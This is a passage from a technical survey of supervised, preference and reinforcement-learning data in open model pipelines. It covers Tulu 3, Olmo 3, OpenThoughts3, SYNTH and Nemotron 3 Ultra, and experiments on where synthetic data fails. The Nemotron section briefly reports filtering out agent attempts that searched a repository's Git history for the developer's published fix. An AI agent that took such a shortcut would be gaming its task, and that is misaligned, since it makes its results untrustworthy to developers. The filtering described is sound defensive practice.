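*Tulu 3* (2024) lists the sources of 939,344 SFT prompts. Ai2's researchers first surveyed public datasets, then had a model write tasks for skills that those datasets covered poorly. They steered it with about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub. This produced 284,919 tasks in mathematics, coding and precise instruction following, or 30% of the total. Another 100,000 prompts came from WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had answered real users. The researchers left out ShareGPT, a similar collection, because the users who posted their conversations there had never agreed to have them released as training data.

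The Tülu 3 paper found that targeted tasks improved specific skills, while real queries mattered for general chat. Its evaluations also show that a single chat benchmark can be misleading. An 8B model trained on Magpie data, which uses no documents, won 49.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while Tülu 3 8B won 34.5%. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, the Magpie model scored 38.8% and Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4%. Formatting failures caused some of the lowest scores in these comparisons, but they probably don't explain all of a gap this wide. Several of the earlier comparisons of grounded and ungrounded data rely heavily on AlpacaEval 2.

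Ai2 used almost the same mix, with 939,104 prompts, for the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2. It tried dropping the multilingual examples, since OLMo 2 was not meant to be multilingual, but restored them after the average score fell by about half a point.

For the 1B and 32B versions, they cut the mix to 866,138 prompts. They removed instructions that mentioned a model's knowledge cutoff date, because these seemed to make the trained model invent cutoff dates and open its answers with "As an AI language model". For two of the mathematics sets, they also had a model solve each persona-based problem five times and kept only the problems on which a majority of the solutions agreed. No model size was trained on both mixes, so the published scores can't show whether the cut helped.

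### The supervised data in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 calls their post-training data Dolci. The Instruct version has 2,152,112 SFT examples, 73% of which come from the eight sources below, each with more than 100,000 examples.

| Source | Examples | Where the tasks come from | Kind of task |
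|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Reasoning | 310,572 | Problems with checkable answers | Unclear |
| WildChat | 302,406 | Real users' conversations with chatbots | Real |
| Tool use | 227,579 | Mostly requests that a model invented for existing tools | Mostly synthetic, weakly grounded |
| Python Algorithms | 186,345 | Existing coding datasets, including competition problems | Mixed |
| Logic Puzzles | 159,882 | Puzzles | Unclear |
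| Persona MATH | 149,958 | Problems that a model wrote for personas | Ungrounded synthetic |
| Precise instruction following | 136,833 | Existing prompts with added rules | Mixed |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,270 | Coding tasks that a model wrote and then made harder | Ungrounded synthetic |

The last column is an interpretation, since Ai2 doesn't sort its data this way. Two entries are undecided because a logic puzzle or a "verifiable" problem could come from a person, a model or a program.

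None of the eight is a clear example of questions written from documents, and the best examples are smaller. In about 22,600 of the tool-use records, an agent looks up scientific papers to answer questions about their contents or citations. Another 99,268 examples use science questions from OpenThoughts3, which draws them from a physics forum and chemistry textbooks.

Ai2 used both simulated and real tools in its tool-use data because simulation gave more variety and real tools gave more complex examples. In 200,000 simulated records, a model wrote the user's request, the assistant's messages and the tool's replies. These records cover 42,600 different functions, whereas the agents that used real tools had only 8 functions for scientific papers and 3 for web search. But 76% of the web-search records needed more than one step per request, compared with 24% of the simulated ones.

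Even the WildChat examples combine real user prompts with synthetic answers. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with new ones from GPT-4.1.

Olmo 3 Think has a similar number of SFT examples, about 2.27 million for the 7B model, but far fewer distinct questions. Its largest source has 752,997 mathematics examples with 16 answers per question, or about 47,000 questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated most of the mathematics and code answers, and DeepSeek-R1 generated those for chat and safety. The researchers removed unfinished reasoning, code that failed model-written tests, heavy repetition, and answers that named another developer. They also removed or reduced the number of WildChat requests that are of little use for training a text model, such as requests for images.

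To choose the mix, they trained models on a base set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one category. The table gives some of the results.

| Model type and added data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, nothing added | 29.0 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Instruct, WildChat | 30.9 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| Instruct, precise instructions | 30.7 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Instruct, mathematics | 29.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
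| Think, nothing added | 39.2 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Think, WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| Think, persona-based instructions | 45.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 |

WildChat gave the Instruct model the highest average of any category, but nearly all of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the average rises by only about 0.3 points. For the Think model, tasks invented for personas had a higher average than real conversations, but only because of IFEval, which tests the skill those tasks were written to teach. Without IFEval, real conversations are slightly ahead (43.6 to 42.9).

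Each kind of data mostly improved the skill it resembled. In the two Think datasets, DeepSeek-R1 also generated the answers for the conversations, while QwQ-32B generated those for the persona tasks, and the persona answers had to pass a check. The runs were therefore a poor way to compare real tasks with synthetic ones, though they were a sensible way to pick a mix.

### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

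For preference tuning, Ettinger and colleagues used a strong model, Qwen3 32B, to write the chosen response to each prompt and a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, to write the rejected response. They call this delta learning because the model being trained learns from the difference between the two responses.

An experiment with the 7B Think model supports the name. A development version averaged 70.3 after SFT. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while preference tuning on the same prompts and chosen responses, each paired with a rejected response, raised it to 72.9. Whether this data helps or hurts therefore depends on the training method, which labels such as "synthetic" or "grounded" don't describe.

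The Instruct model's preference data had a related problem. Ai2 had built OLMo 2's pairs by having GPT-4o rate responses from a pool of 20 models. When the researchers updated the pool and the judge, the average score went from 55.5 to 55.4. They suspected that the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Including weak models in the pool and always rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

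The reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3 Think uses 104,869 prompts. Many are existing mathematics problems, and others are instructions with up to five checkable rules. For most of the code problems, a model rewrote the problem, solved it and wrote the tests. The researchers kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, then removed the tests that the solution failed. This assumes that the solution is right whenever it disagrees with a test. For the 7B model, they also had the starting model try each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts it got right more than five times.

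Real conversations needed cleaning because they were repetitive, a problem more often associated with synthetic data. Real users repeat different things from a model. WildChat contains a lot of role-play, so in an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and one called Monika 1,243 times. The researchers capped each character at ten appearances.

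### OpenThoughts3 and the source of the question

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to design the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts3. They changed one step of the pipeline at a time. For each change, they generated 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight mathematics, code and science benchmarks.

The first experiments compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of math questions and 14 of science questions. People wrote the questions in some sources, and a model wrote them in others, either from existing text or with little or no source material. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question, even those that already had an answer, so all the answers came from the same model. Most of the comparisons in earlier sections don't control for which model wrote the answers.

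Human-written questions did not consistently beat synthetic ones. On the mathematics benchmarks, the best model-written source scored 58.8 and the best human-written source scored 58.5, a difference well within the margin of error. In science, questions that a model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks scored 45.3, and physics questions from the Stack Exchange forum scored 43.2. In code, however, human-written questions from programming competitions and a code-golf forum scored highest (27.5 and 25.3).

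The choice of source within a subject mattered far more. Averaged across all eight benchmarks, the best code source scored 17.2 points higher than the worst. "Human-written" and "synthetic" are evidently too broad to predict how well a source will work. The sources also differed in topic and difficulty, and Guha and colleagues repeated questions when a source had fewer than 31,600, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grounding either.

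They then carried the best sources forward and tested the later steps.

| Choice | Options | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of code sources | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 39.9, 41.3, 38.6, 37.0, 36.4 |
| Answers per science question, exact duplicates removed | 1, 4, 16 | 35.0, 35.8, 36.2 |
| Selection of mathematics answers | Random, GPT verification | 41.6, 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 44.2, 41.6, 30.6 |

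Using more than two sources made the model worse. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity. If so, variety is less likely to be the reason that documents help. However, they added the highest-ranked sources first, so every larger mix also contained worse questions. The experiment shows that added variety doesn't always make up for lower quality, but it provides little evidence about variety among equally good questions.

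In the second row, each question has 16 answers, so 31,600 examples need only about 2,000 questions. The model still did at least as well as with one answer to each of many more questions. For this kind of training, a few thousand good questions may be enough if the teacher solves them in different ways. Extending this to factual knowledge would be risky, because restating a date 16 times adds little, while each new solution to a geometry problem can teach something.

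Filtering the questions improved on random selection by about 6% for code and 4% for mathematics. For code, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of the questions and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a model wrote the longest responses.

Checking the answers brought no clear benefit. Training on all 63,200 unfiltered mathematics answers gave a score of 41.9, about the same as training on a random half of them. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier case for verification, because a strong teacher makes few errors for a checker to remove, and a long attempt with a wrong final answer may still contain useful reasoning.

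The choice of teacher has the largest effect in the table, and a model's own test scores are a poor guide to its value as a teacher. QwQ-32B was the best teacher for all three subjects, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 23 points higher on an engineering entrance exam.

*WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) collects responses from more than 50 open models to real WildChat prompts, making it easier to study how the choice of responding model matters for ordinary chat. A training mix that Feuer and Hegde built from this collection outperformed Tülu 3's SFT mix while using 40% as many examples. A developer who adopts WildChat's human-written prompts therefore still has an important choice to make about which model answers them.

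The final OpenThoughts3 dataset has 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples, all with answers generated by QwQ-32B. A 7B model trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The dataset's mathematics questions became the largest source for Olmo 3 Think.

### SYNTH and training in a single stage

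SYNTH, published in September 2026, relies on documents much more heavily. *It's All Training* describes how its developers trained models from scratch on almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, with no separate SFT or reinforcement learning. The seeds are about 58,000 articles, mostly ones that Wikipedia's editors have listed as vital. The main part of the dataset comes from four steps:

1. A frontier model writes sample questions, reasoning and answers, which the developers use to train two smaller helper models.
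2. The first helper writes about 100 questions for each passage. A program sets the language, difficulty, style and type of user at random, because a single large model given rotating instructions kept producing similar questions.
3. A search finds a second, related passage.
4. The second helper gets the question and both passages, and writes the reasoning and the answer.

In a fifth of the examples, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these, a student model could learn to answer every question confidently. Some of SYNTH is not grounded. The arithmetic problems come from templates with changed numbers, and the creative-writing tasks don't depend on the seed topics.

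To test factual precision, the researchers asked models about 500 subjects from the seed articles. Another model split each response into separate claims and compared them with the Wikipedia article.

| Model | Correct, of claims the article could settle | Correct, of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.6B | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH, 13B, 1B active | 81.7% | 46.3% |
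| OLMoE, 7B, 1B active | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16B, 2.8B active | 82.9% | 38.3% |

The last three models use only some of their weights, the "active" ones, for each token. The paper states that SYNTH models lead on both measures at every size, but among these three, the other two have slightly higher precision than the SYNTH model, by less than the margin of error. SYNTH's advantage on the second measure is clear, and impressive given that its 0.6B model was trained on 158 billion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion.

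But the test favors SYNTH because every subject came from an article that its models had trained on about 100 times. On 600 other Wikipedia subjects, the larger SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, and its precision on the rest was 62%, down from 82% on the first test. OLMoE declined only 7% and kept a precision of 81%. Grounding the data in chosen documents taught the model the content of those documents and, to some extent, to decline questions about other subjects.

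Two ablations narrow down the cause. In the first, the researchers trained one model of the same 0.6B design on ordinary English Wikipedia text and another on educational PDFs, then fine-tuned both on chat data. The model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher than these two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. The Wikipedia model was trained on real articles, so access to the facts can't explain the whole difference. In the second ablation, removing the written reasoning from SYNTH left factual recall almost unchanged but lowered scores by 9 points on a test of truthfulness and by 10 on a test of nuclear engineering.

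Neither ablation includes a model trained on similar questions and answers written without the passages. SYNTH differs from plain Wikipedia in its format, repetition, refusals and use of a frontier model's reasoning, and any of these could explain much of the lead.

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the source documents, because it changed them while keeping the method the same. The researchers fine-tuned the 0.6B model for telecommunications using synthetic data from Wikipedia articles alone, then from those articles plus technical standards. A judge model scored its answers at 27.8 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 58.7 with Wikipedia alone, and 67.8 with the standards included. However, the standards also added about 30 times as much source text, so their content may not fully explain the higher score.

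### An industrial release

Companies with more computing power combine many of these methods in one model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released in June 2026. The model's SFT data varies greatly by skill.

| Skill | Where the tasks come from | Who writes the answers | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive coding | Programming competition sites | GPT-OSS-120B | Real |
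| Software repair | GitHub issues from public datasets | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder | Mostly real |
| Chat | Opening prompts from LMArena, WildChat and similar datasets | GLM-5, which also plays the user in later turns | Real, then synthetic |
| Web search | Chains of facts in Wikidata, among other sources | Mainly MiniMax and GPT-OSS models | Mostly grounded synthetic |
| Chip design | Open-source hardware designs | The original designers | Grounded synthetic |
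| Tool use in conversation | Simulated users and systems | Models | Synthetic |

For web search, a program starts from a well-connected entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and follows four to eight links to other entries. Answering the resulting question requires every link in the chain, much like the film-and-director example in Source2Synth. A teacher model then has to find the answer with a real search engine.

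The chip-design data is a form of instruction backtranslation. A model writes a specification for a working design from an open-source project, and the design serves as the answer. For debugging tasks, the pipeline puts a realistic fault into the design and uses the original as the solution, as SWE-smith does with software. About 1.2 million examples remained after syntax checks and a comparison of each design with its description.

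Developers can also use checks to pick the best of several correct answers. For code that runs on graphics processors, NVIDIA generated several candidates per task, rejected any that failed to compile or gave wrong numerical results, and kept the fastest.

Software repair needed a check on behavior, because an agent can fix a bug in ways that a student model shouldn't copy. The filter removed attempts in which the agent never ran the tests, kept undoing its own edits or left debugging code behind. It also removed attempts that used certain commands of Git, the software that records a project's history, because a real repository's later history may contain the developer's own fix, which an agent could look up. When NVIDIA trained a specialized software model with reinforcement learning, it also deleted the later history and blocked downloads from GitHub. Invented tasks have a small advantage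 over real ones here, because they have no published solution to leak.

After SFT and RLVR, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialized teachers and combined their capabilities through two rounds of on-policy distillation. The origin of the SFT tasks is therefore only one of many influences on the finished model.

### What the pipelines have in common

The releases from Ai2 and NVIDIA follow roughly the same pattern. Chat data starts from real users' prompts, while math and code data draw heavily on problems people have already published. Models write nearly all the answers. Developers add invented tasks where they can't find enough real ones, such as for following precise instructions or using unusual tools. They check the output with programs wherever possible.

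The pipelines share much of their data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A popular source can spread without anyone testing it against an alternative. Olmo 3 includes tasks from Tülu 3, OpenThoughts3 and an earlier Nemotron release. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses WildChat and SWE-smith, and takes its safety data and some of its search data from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which came with a public collection of post-training datasets. Other researchers also build on such collections. For example, every model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trains on 200,000 conversations from three Nemotron datasets.

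Developers also choose data sources for reasons unrelated to how much the data improves the model. For one public dataset, NVIDIA kept about 21,700 of more than 97,000 web-research examples because only those had sources cleared for commercial use. Real coding problems often come with tests, which makes them convenient whether or not their realism improves training.

A finished model's score doesn't show how much each of these influences contributed. Ai2 produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by extending reinforcement learning on the same prompts from 750 to 2,300 steps, and its score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Someone comparing that model with a rival could easily have attributed the difference in scores to the data. The wide use of real sources in open pipelines shows that experienced developers find them worth having, but it doesn't show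 that grounding caused the gains.

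## Where synthetic data fails or gives uneven gains

Developers who publish their pipelines mostly describe the data they kept, so the clearest examples of failure come from experiments designed to find them. Several of these failures also occur with human-written data or with data built from real documents.

### Style without ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested a belief many people held at the time, that a small open model could nearly match ChatGPT after training on its answers. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's output. Their main dataset had about 50,000 conversations users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

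Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the same kind of training lowered the student models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Trivia questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

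Gudibande and colleagues found that LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT's outputs learned its style. After training, LLaMA wrote a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13%, and the share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But when asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best imitation model wrote a neat list of differences that was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' ratings.

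Much of the broad dataset came from real users, whereas ChatGPT generated the trivia from its own knowledge, starting from ten example questions. The generated questions worked better here because they resembled the test. About 6,000 questions were too few to teach many of the facts the test covers, so the student model probably learned mainly to give the short answers that exact-match scoring requires. Some of the decline after broad training may likewise reflect more conversational answers rather than lost knowledge.

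Later work on distilling reasoning overturned part of the conclusion of Gudibande and colleagues, who had found that broad imitation didn't improve coding or problem solving. Training a 32B Qwen model on Claude's successful bug fixes made it much better on SWE-bench Verified, which is scored by running test suites, so a confident tone can't inflate the results. Training on OpenThoughts3, whose answers all came from QwQ-32B, also produced a strong 7B reasoning model.

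These students started from far better base models than LLaMA, and their training focused on the skills that the benchmarks test. Their results fit two of the 2023 findings: narrow imitation works, and a better base model helps more than extra imitation data. The warning that broad chat data teaches few facts and makes a student's mistakes harder to notice still seems right.

Reasoning data from a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), several teacher models answered the same prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student on each teacher's answers. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on CL-bench, which tests learning from material in the prompt. Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, at 27.0, but its student scored lowest. That student's reasoning was about as long as Kimi-K3's but not as good.

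### Facts the student does not know

Gudibande and colleagues also warned that training a model to state facts it doesn't know could teach it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

Researchers first tested which questions Google's PaLM 2 could answer correctly. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers from each prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on other questions.

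PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes. The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8%. On questions that PaLM 2 had reliably answered before fine-tuning, this model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

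A simple equation fits most of the results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the training facts are known. If the model learns all of them and a tenth of the unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 40.1%. If it also learns the rest of the unknown facts, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

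This complicates the use of grounded data, because a document adds the most information when it contains facts the generator lacks, and the student often lacks those facts too. Post-training usually makes only one or two passes over the data, which should limit the harm. But a pipeline that writes 100 questions about one passage repeats the same facts many times, so the number of passes may understate how thoroughly the student learns them.

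Later experiments show that the damage from new facts depends on what else is in the training data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes, such as a birth year and a university, and taught a model about some of them in advance. When all the later training examples about one attribute involved unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. The same number of unknown facts did less damage when the training data also included known facts of the same type. Adding a small amount of known material late in training undid much of the damage.

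A company that trains a model only on new product codes might get better results by mixing in some codes the model has already learned.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other known facts first reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When the new facts were about invented places with realistic names, the model began to make mistakes about real places. When the researchers replaced the names with random identification codes, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. The forgetting therefore probably comes from interference between similar names rather than a lack of storage space.

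The remedy adds a penalty to the usual training objective when the model's predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

The effect was smaller on realistic data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the runs, but only 2.6 points below its starting value. With the penalty, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting value, and the AlpacaEval score was also slightly higher.

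Human-written answers can cause the same problem. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant and compared four ways of changing the answers. In the most effective one, they split each human answer into claims, asked the base model five questions about each claim, and had a teacher model remove the claims that the base model couldn't consistently recall. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims in those biographies against Wikipedia.

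| Answers used for training | Supported claims, share | Supported claims, number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The base model's own answers | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Its own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human answers without claims the base model found unlikely | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human answers without claims the base model couldn't recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

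The last method made the answers more reliable, but much of the improvement came from refusing to answer. The model refused half of the requests and gave only about half as many correct facts. Becker and colleagues found that most of the refusals were about people the ordinary model invented things about, so many of the refusals were reasonable.

The second row shows that a model's own words are not necessarily safe for it to learn from. Checking them against Wikipedia helped, but a source check only establishes whether a claim is true. A true claim can still be unsuitable for a student that does not know it.

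### Poor examples from good documents

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, with 100,000 examples from each dataset, SynthQuestions led on GSM8K but not on every benchmark. The comparison also includes OpenHermes, which combines many existing datasets and so isn't a clean example of either grounded or ungrounded data.

| Dataset | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes (mixture) | 78.62 | 29.80 | 32.32 | 48.08 |
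| GenQA (no documents) | 72.63 | 29.74 | 33.33 | 42.21 |
| MAmmoTH2 (extracted pairs) | 68.02 | 35.48 | 25.76 | 41.61 |
| SynthQuestions (imagined users) | 79.91 | 41.22 | 28.12 | 48.68 |

MAmmoTH2's extracted pairs gave the worst score on grade-school problems but the second-best on competition mathematics. SynthQuestions led in both kinds of mathematics but trailed OpenHermes and GenQA on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SynthQuestions needs better coverage of biology, physics and chemistry.

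The GPQA differences are weak evidence for that. GPQA Diamond, the most commonly used version, has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and all four scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. SynthQuestions may also have been scored on a different version of the test. Its 28.12% isn't a possible score on 198 questions, although the other three scores are, and it matches 126 correct answers out of 448, the size of the full GPQA set. With the 14B student, SynthQuestions scored 34.34%, ahead of OpenHermes at 32.32% but still behind GenQA at 38.38%.

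Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in a broader comparison, *HSS-Synth*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on up to 230,000 examples from each of 15 datasets, including their own humanities and social sciences dataset. They averaged scores over eight abilities, such as writing, emotional understanding, world knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Dataset | Starting material | Average |
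|---|---|---|
| HSS-Synth | Web documents | 57.8 |
| WebR-Pro | Web documents | 55.5 |
| Magpie | None | 54.6 |
| SynthQuestions | Web documents | 53.4 |
| WildChat | Real users' prompts | 51.7 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | Web documents | 47.4 |
| WRAP, reproduced | Web documents | 42.5 |
| LongForm, reproduced | Web documents | 37.6 |

Document-based datasets ranked both highest and lowest. The paper lists the model's average before fine-tuning as 50.7, but the eight scores it reports for that model average 47.9. Compared with 47.9, the model's average was lower after fine-tuning on any of the last three datasets in the table.

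Different models wrote most of these datasets, so their ranking isn't a fair test of whether using documents helps. Nemotron-CC-HQ also comes from a pre-training collection and may be poor material for fine-tuning. The comparison among HSS-Synth, WRAP and LongForm is much fairer, because Peng and colleagues built all three from the same documents with the same model. WRAP rephrases documents, and LongForm writes a basic instruction for each one. HSS-Synth adds a persona and detailed requirements to the instruction, checks that the instruction and document match, and shows the document to the model that writes the answer. These choices raised its score by 15 to 20 points.

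In the last step, showing the answering model the document as well as the instruction raised the average score from 55.2 to 57.8. Instruction following improved by nine points and reading comprehension by almost eight, but world knowledge fell by 0.4. If the document helped by supplying facts, one would expect at least some gain in world knowledge. The grounded answers were more than a third shorter, which may explain part of the improvement on tests that require brief or precisely formatted replies.

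### A few human examples

Replacing a little synthetic data with human data is another way to look for what the synthetic data lacks. Ashok and May (2024) did this in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, using eight human datasets for fact verification and questions about a given passage. GPT-3.5 wrote a synthetic counterpart to each human example from the same source text. Ashok and May then trained Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number the same.

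Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones usually had little effect, but replacing the last 10% sharply reduced performance. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, a score based on word overlap fell from 47.9 with only human data to 44.5 with 90% synthetic data, then to 18.2 with only synthetic data. Replacing just 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples (2.5%) with human ones reliably improved the model.

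GPT-3.5 wrote the data in a single round, so this isn't model collapse. Repetition doesn't explain it either, since 20% of the human claims in FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia subjects, were duplicates, compared with 5.5% of the synthetic ones. Every synthetic example also had a real source.

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples a human one is worth. They trained models on synthetic datasets of different sizes $x$ and fitted the curve $y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$ to the models' scores. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic dataset, measured the new score, and used the curve to find how much synthetic data alone would have achieved it. The table gives the median estimates.

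| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | About 1 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairytaleQA (children's stories) | 36,901 | 185 |

These figures are very sensitive to small errors. If doubling the synthetic data adds half a point, a gain of three points requires six doublings, or 64 times as much data, and a gain of 3.5 points requires seven, or 128 times as much. The mean estimate for FairytaleQA is over 280,000 examples, but Ashok and May advise against taking such numbers literally.

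The human examples probably also taught the model each dataset's conventions, such as how long an answer should be. GPT-3.5's questions and answers were longer than the human ones, and the test sets were human-written. When Ashok and May trained on some fact-verification datasets and tested on another, a few human examples no longer had an outsized effect. Accuracy fell steadily as the synthetic share rose, for example from 83.0% to 76.0% on FEVER. Human data was still better by five to seven points in these tests, but the large benefit of the first 125 human examples seems to depend on their being similar to the test examples.

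A hundred or so human examples are still useful to a developer with a specific task, even if they mostly teach the model the expected format, because they are cheap to collect.

### A side case from pre-training

Results from pre-training don't transfer directly to post-training, because a model in pre-training still has to learn language and most of its facts. But in pre-training too, mixtures of synthetic and real text work well, and some kinds of synthetic text work badly alone. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the 2025 study that found textbook-style text alone worse than web text, got good results when rephrased web pages made up about 30% of the training data. Rephrased pages alone had no clear advantage over ordinary ones.

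DatologyAI's BeyondWeb (2025) also rewrites web documents. The company reported average scores up to 5.1 points higher than with Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and articles, and 2.6 points higher than with an NVIDIA dataset of rewritten web pages. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful rewriting works. Even so, its comparison and the 2025 study both favor rewriting existing pages over writing textbooks.

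*It's All Training* is the main counterexample to the idea that pre-training needs ordinary web text, since its pre-training dataset, SYNTH, is entirely synthetic. But the two web-trained models used for comparison were weak. Each had only 0.6 billion parameters, and one was trained on the same Wikipedia text about 17 times. Both scored at the level of guessing on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, even after training on its question format. The result is good evidence that very small models learn efficiently from SYNTH, but it is little evidence of what larger models need.

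### Data that suits only some students

A dataset can help one model and harm another. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, using no tasks, filters or stronger teacher. They gave a base model only the marker that begins a text, had it generate millions of tokens, and fine-tuned the same model on 5 million of them.

Qwen2.5-0.5B improved in reasoning, mathematics and code after training on synthetic data. Training it on the same amount of existing text from a public collection didn't improve its mathematics and made its coding worse. But repeating the synthetic data procedure with Llama 3.2 1B didn't improve that model's mathematics and made its coding substantially worse.

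Alemohammad and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on text from other models. Its own text worked best, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B is a stronger model, but its text helped less, and text from Llama 3.2 1B often did harm. They conclude that the data has to be compatible with the student, and that such training brings out abilities the student already has.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. One of the largest gains in mathematics appeared early in training and then faded. Qwen's average loss on the text behind that gain was about 9.1 per token, equivalent to giving a typical next token a probability of about 1 in 9,000. Much of the text was probably incoherent, so it's hard to say what the model learned from it. The experiments with different sources used only very small student models.

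Compatibility between teacher and student matters for larger models too. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3B student, and a 4B reasoning model could be a poor teacher for a 14B one. Teachers from families unrelated to the student's often did worse, but neither family nor size reliably predicted the result.

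A developer who copies a successful dataset may therefore get a different result with another base model. A small trial with the intended student model is more informative than the teacher's benchmark scores.

### Scores that mislead

Some uneven gains come from how researchers measure them. Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and one that estimates the result if the competing answers were equally long. On Qwen2.5-14B, SynthQuestions beat OpenHermes by 22.2% to 13.2% on the raw measure. After the length correction, OpenHermes was slightly ahead, at 24.9% to 24.3%.

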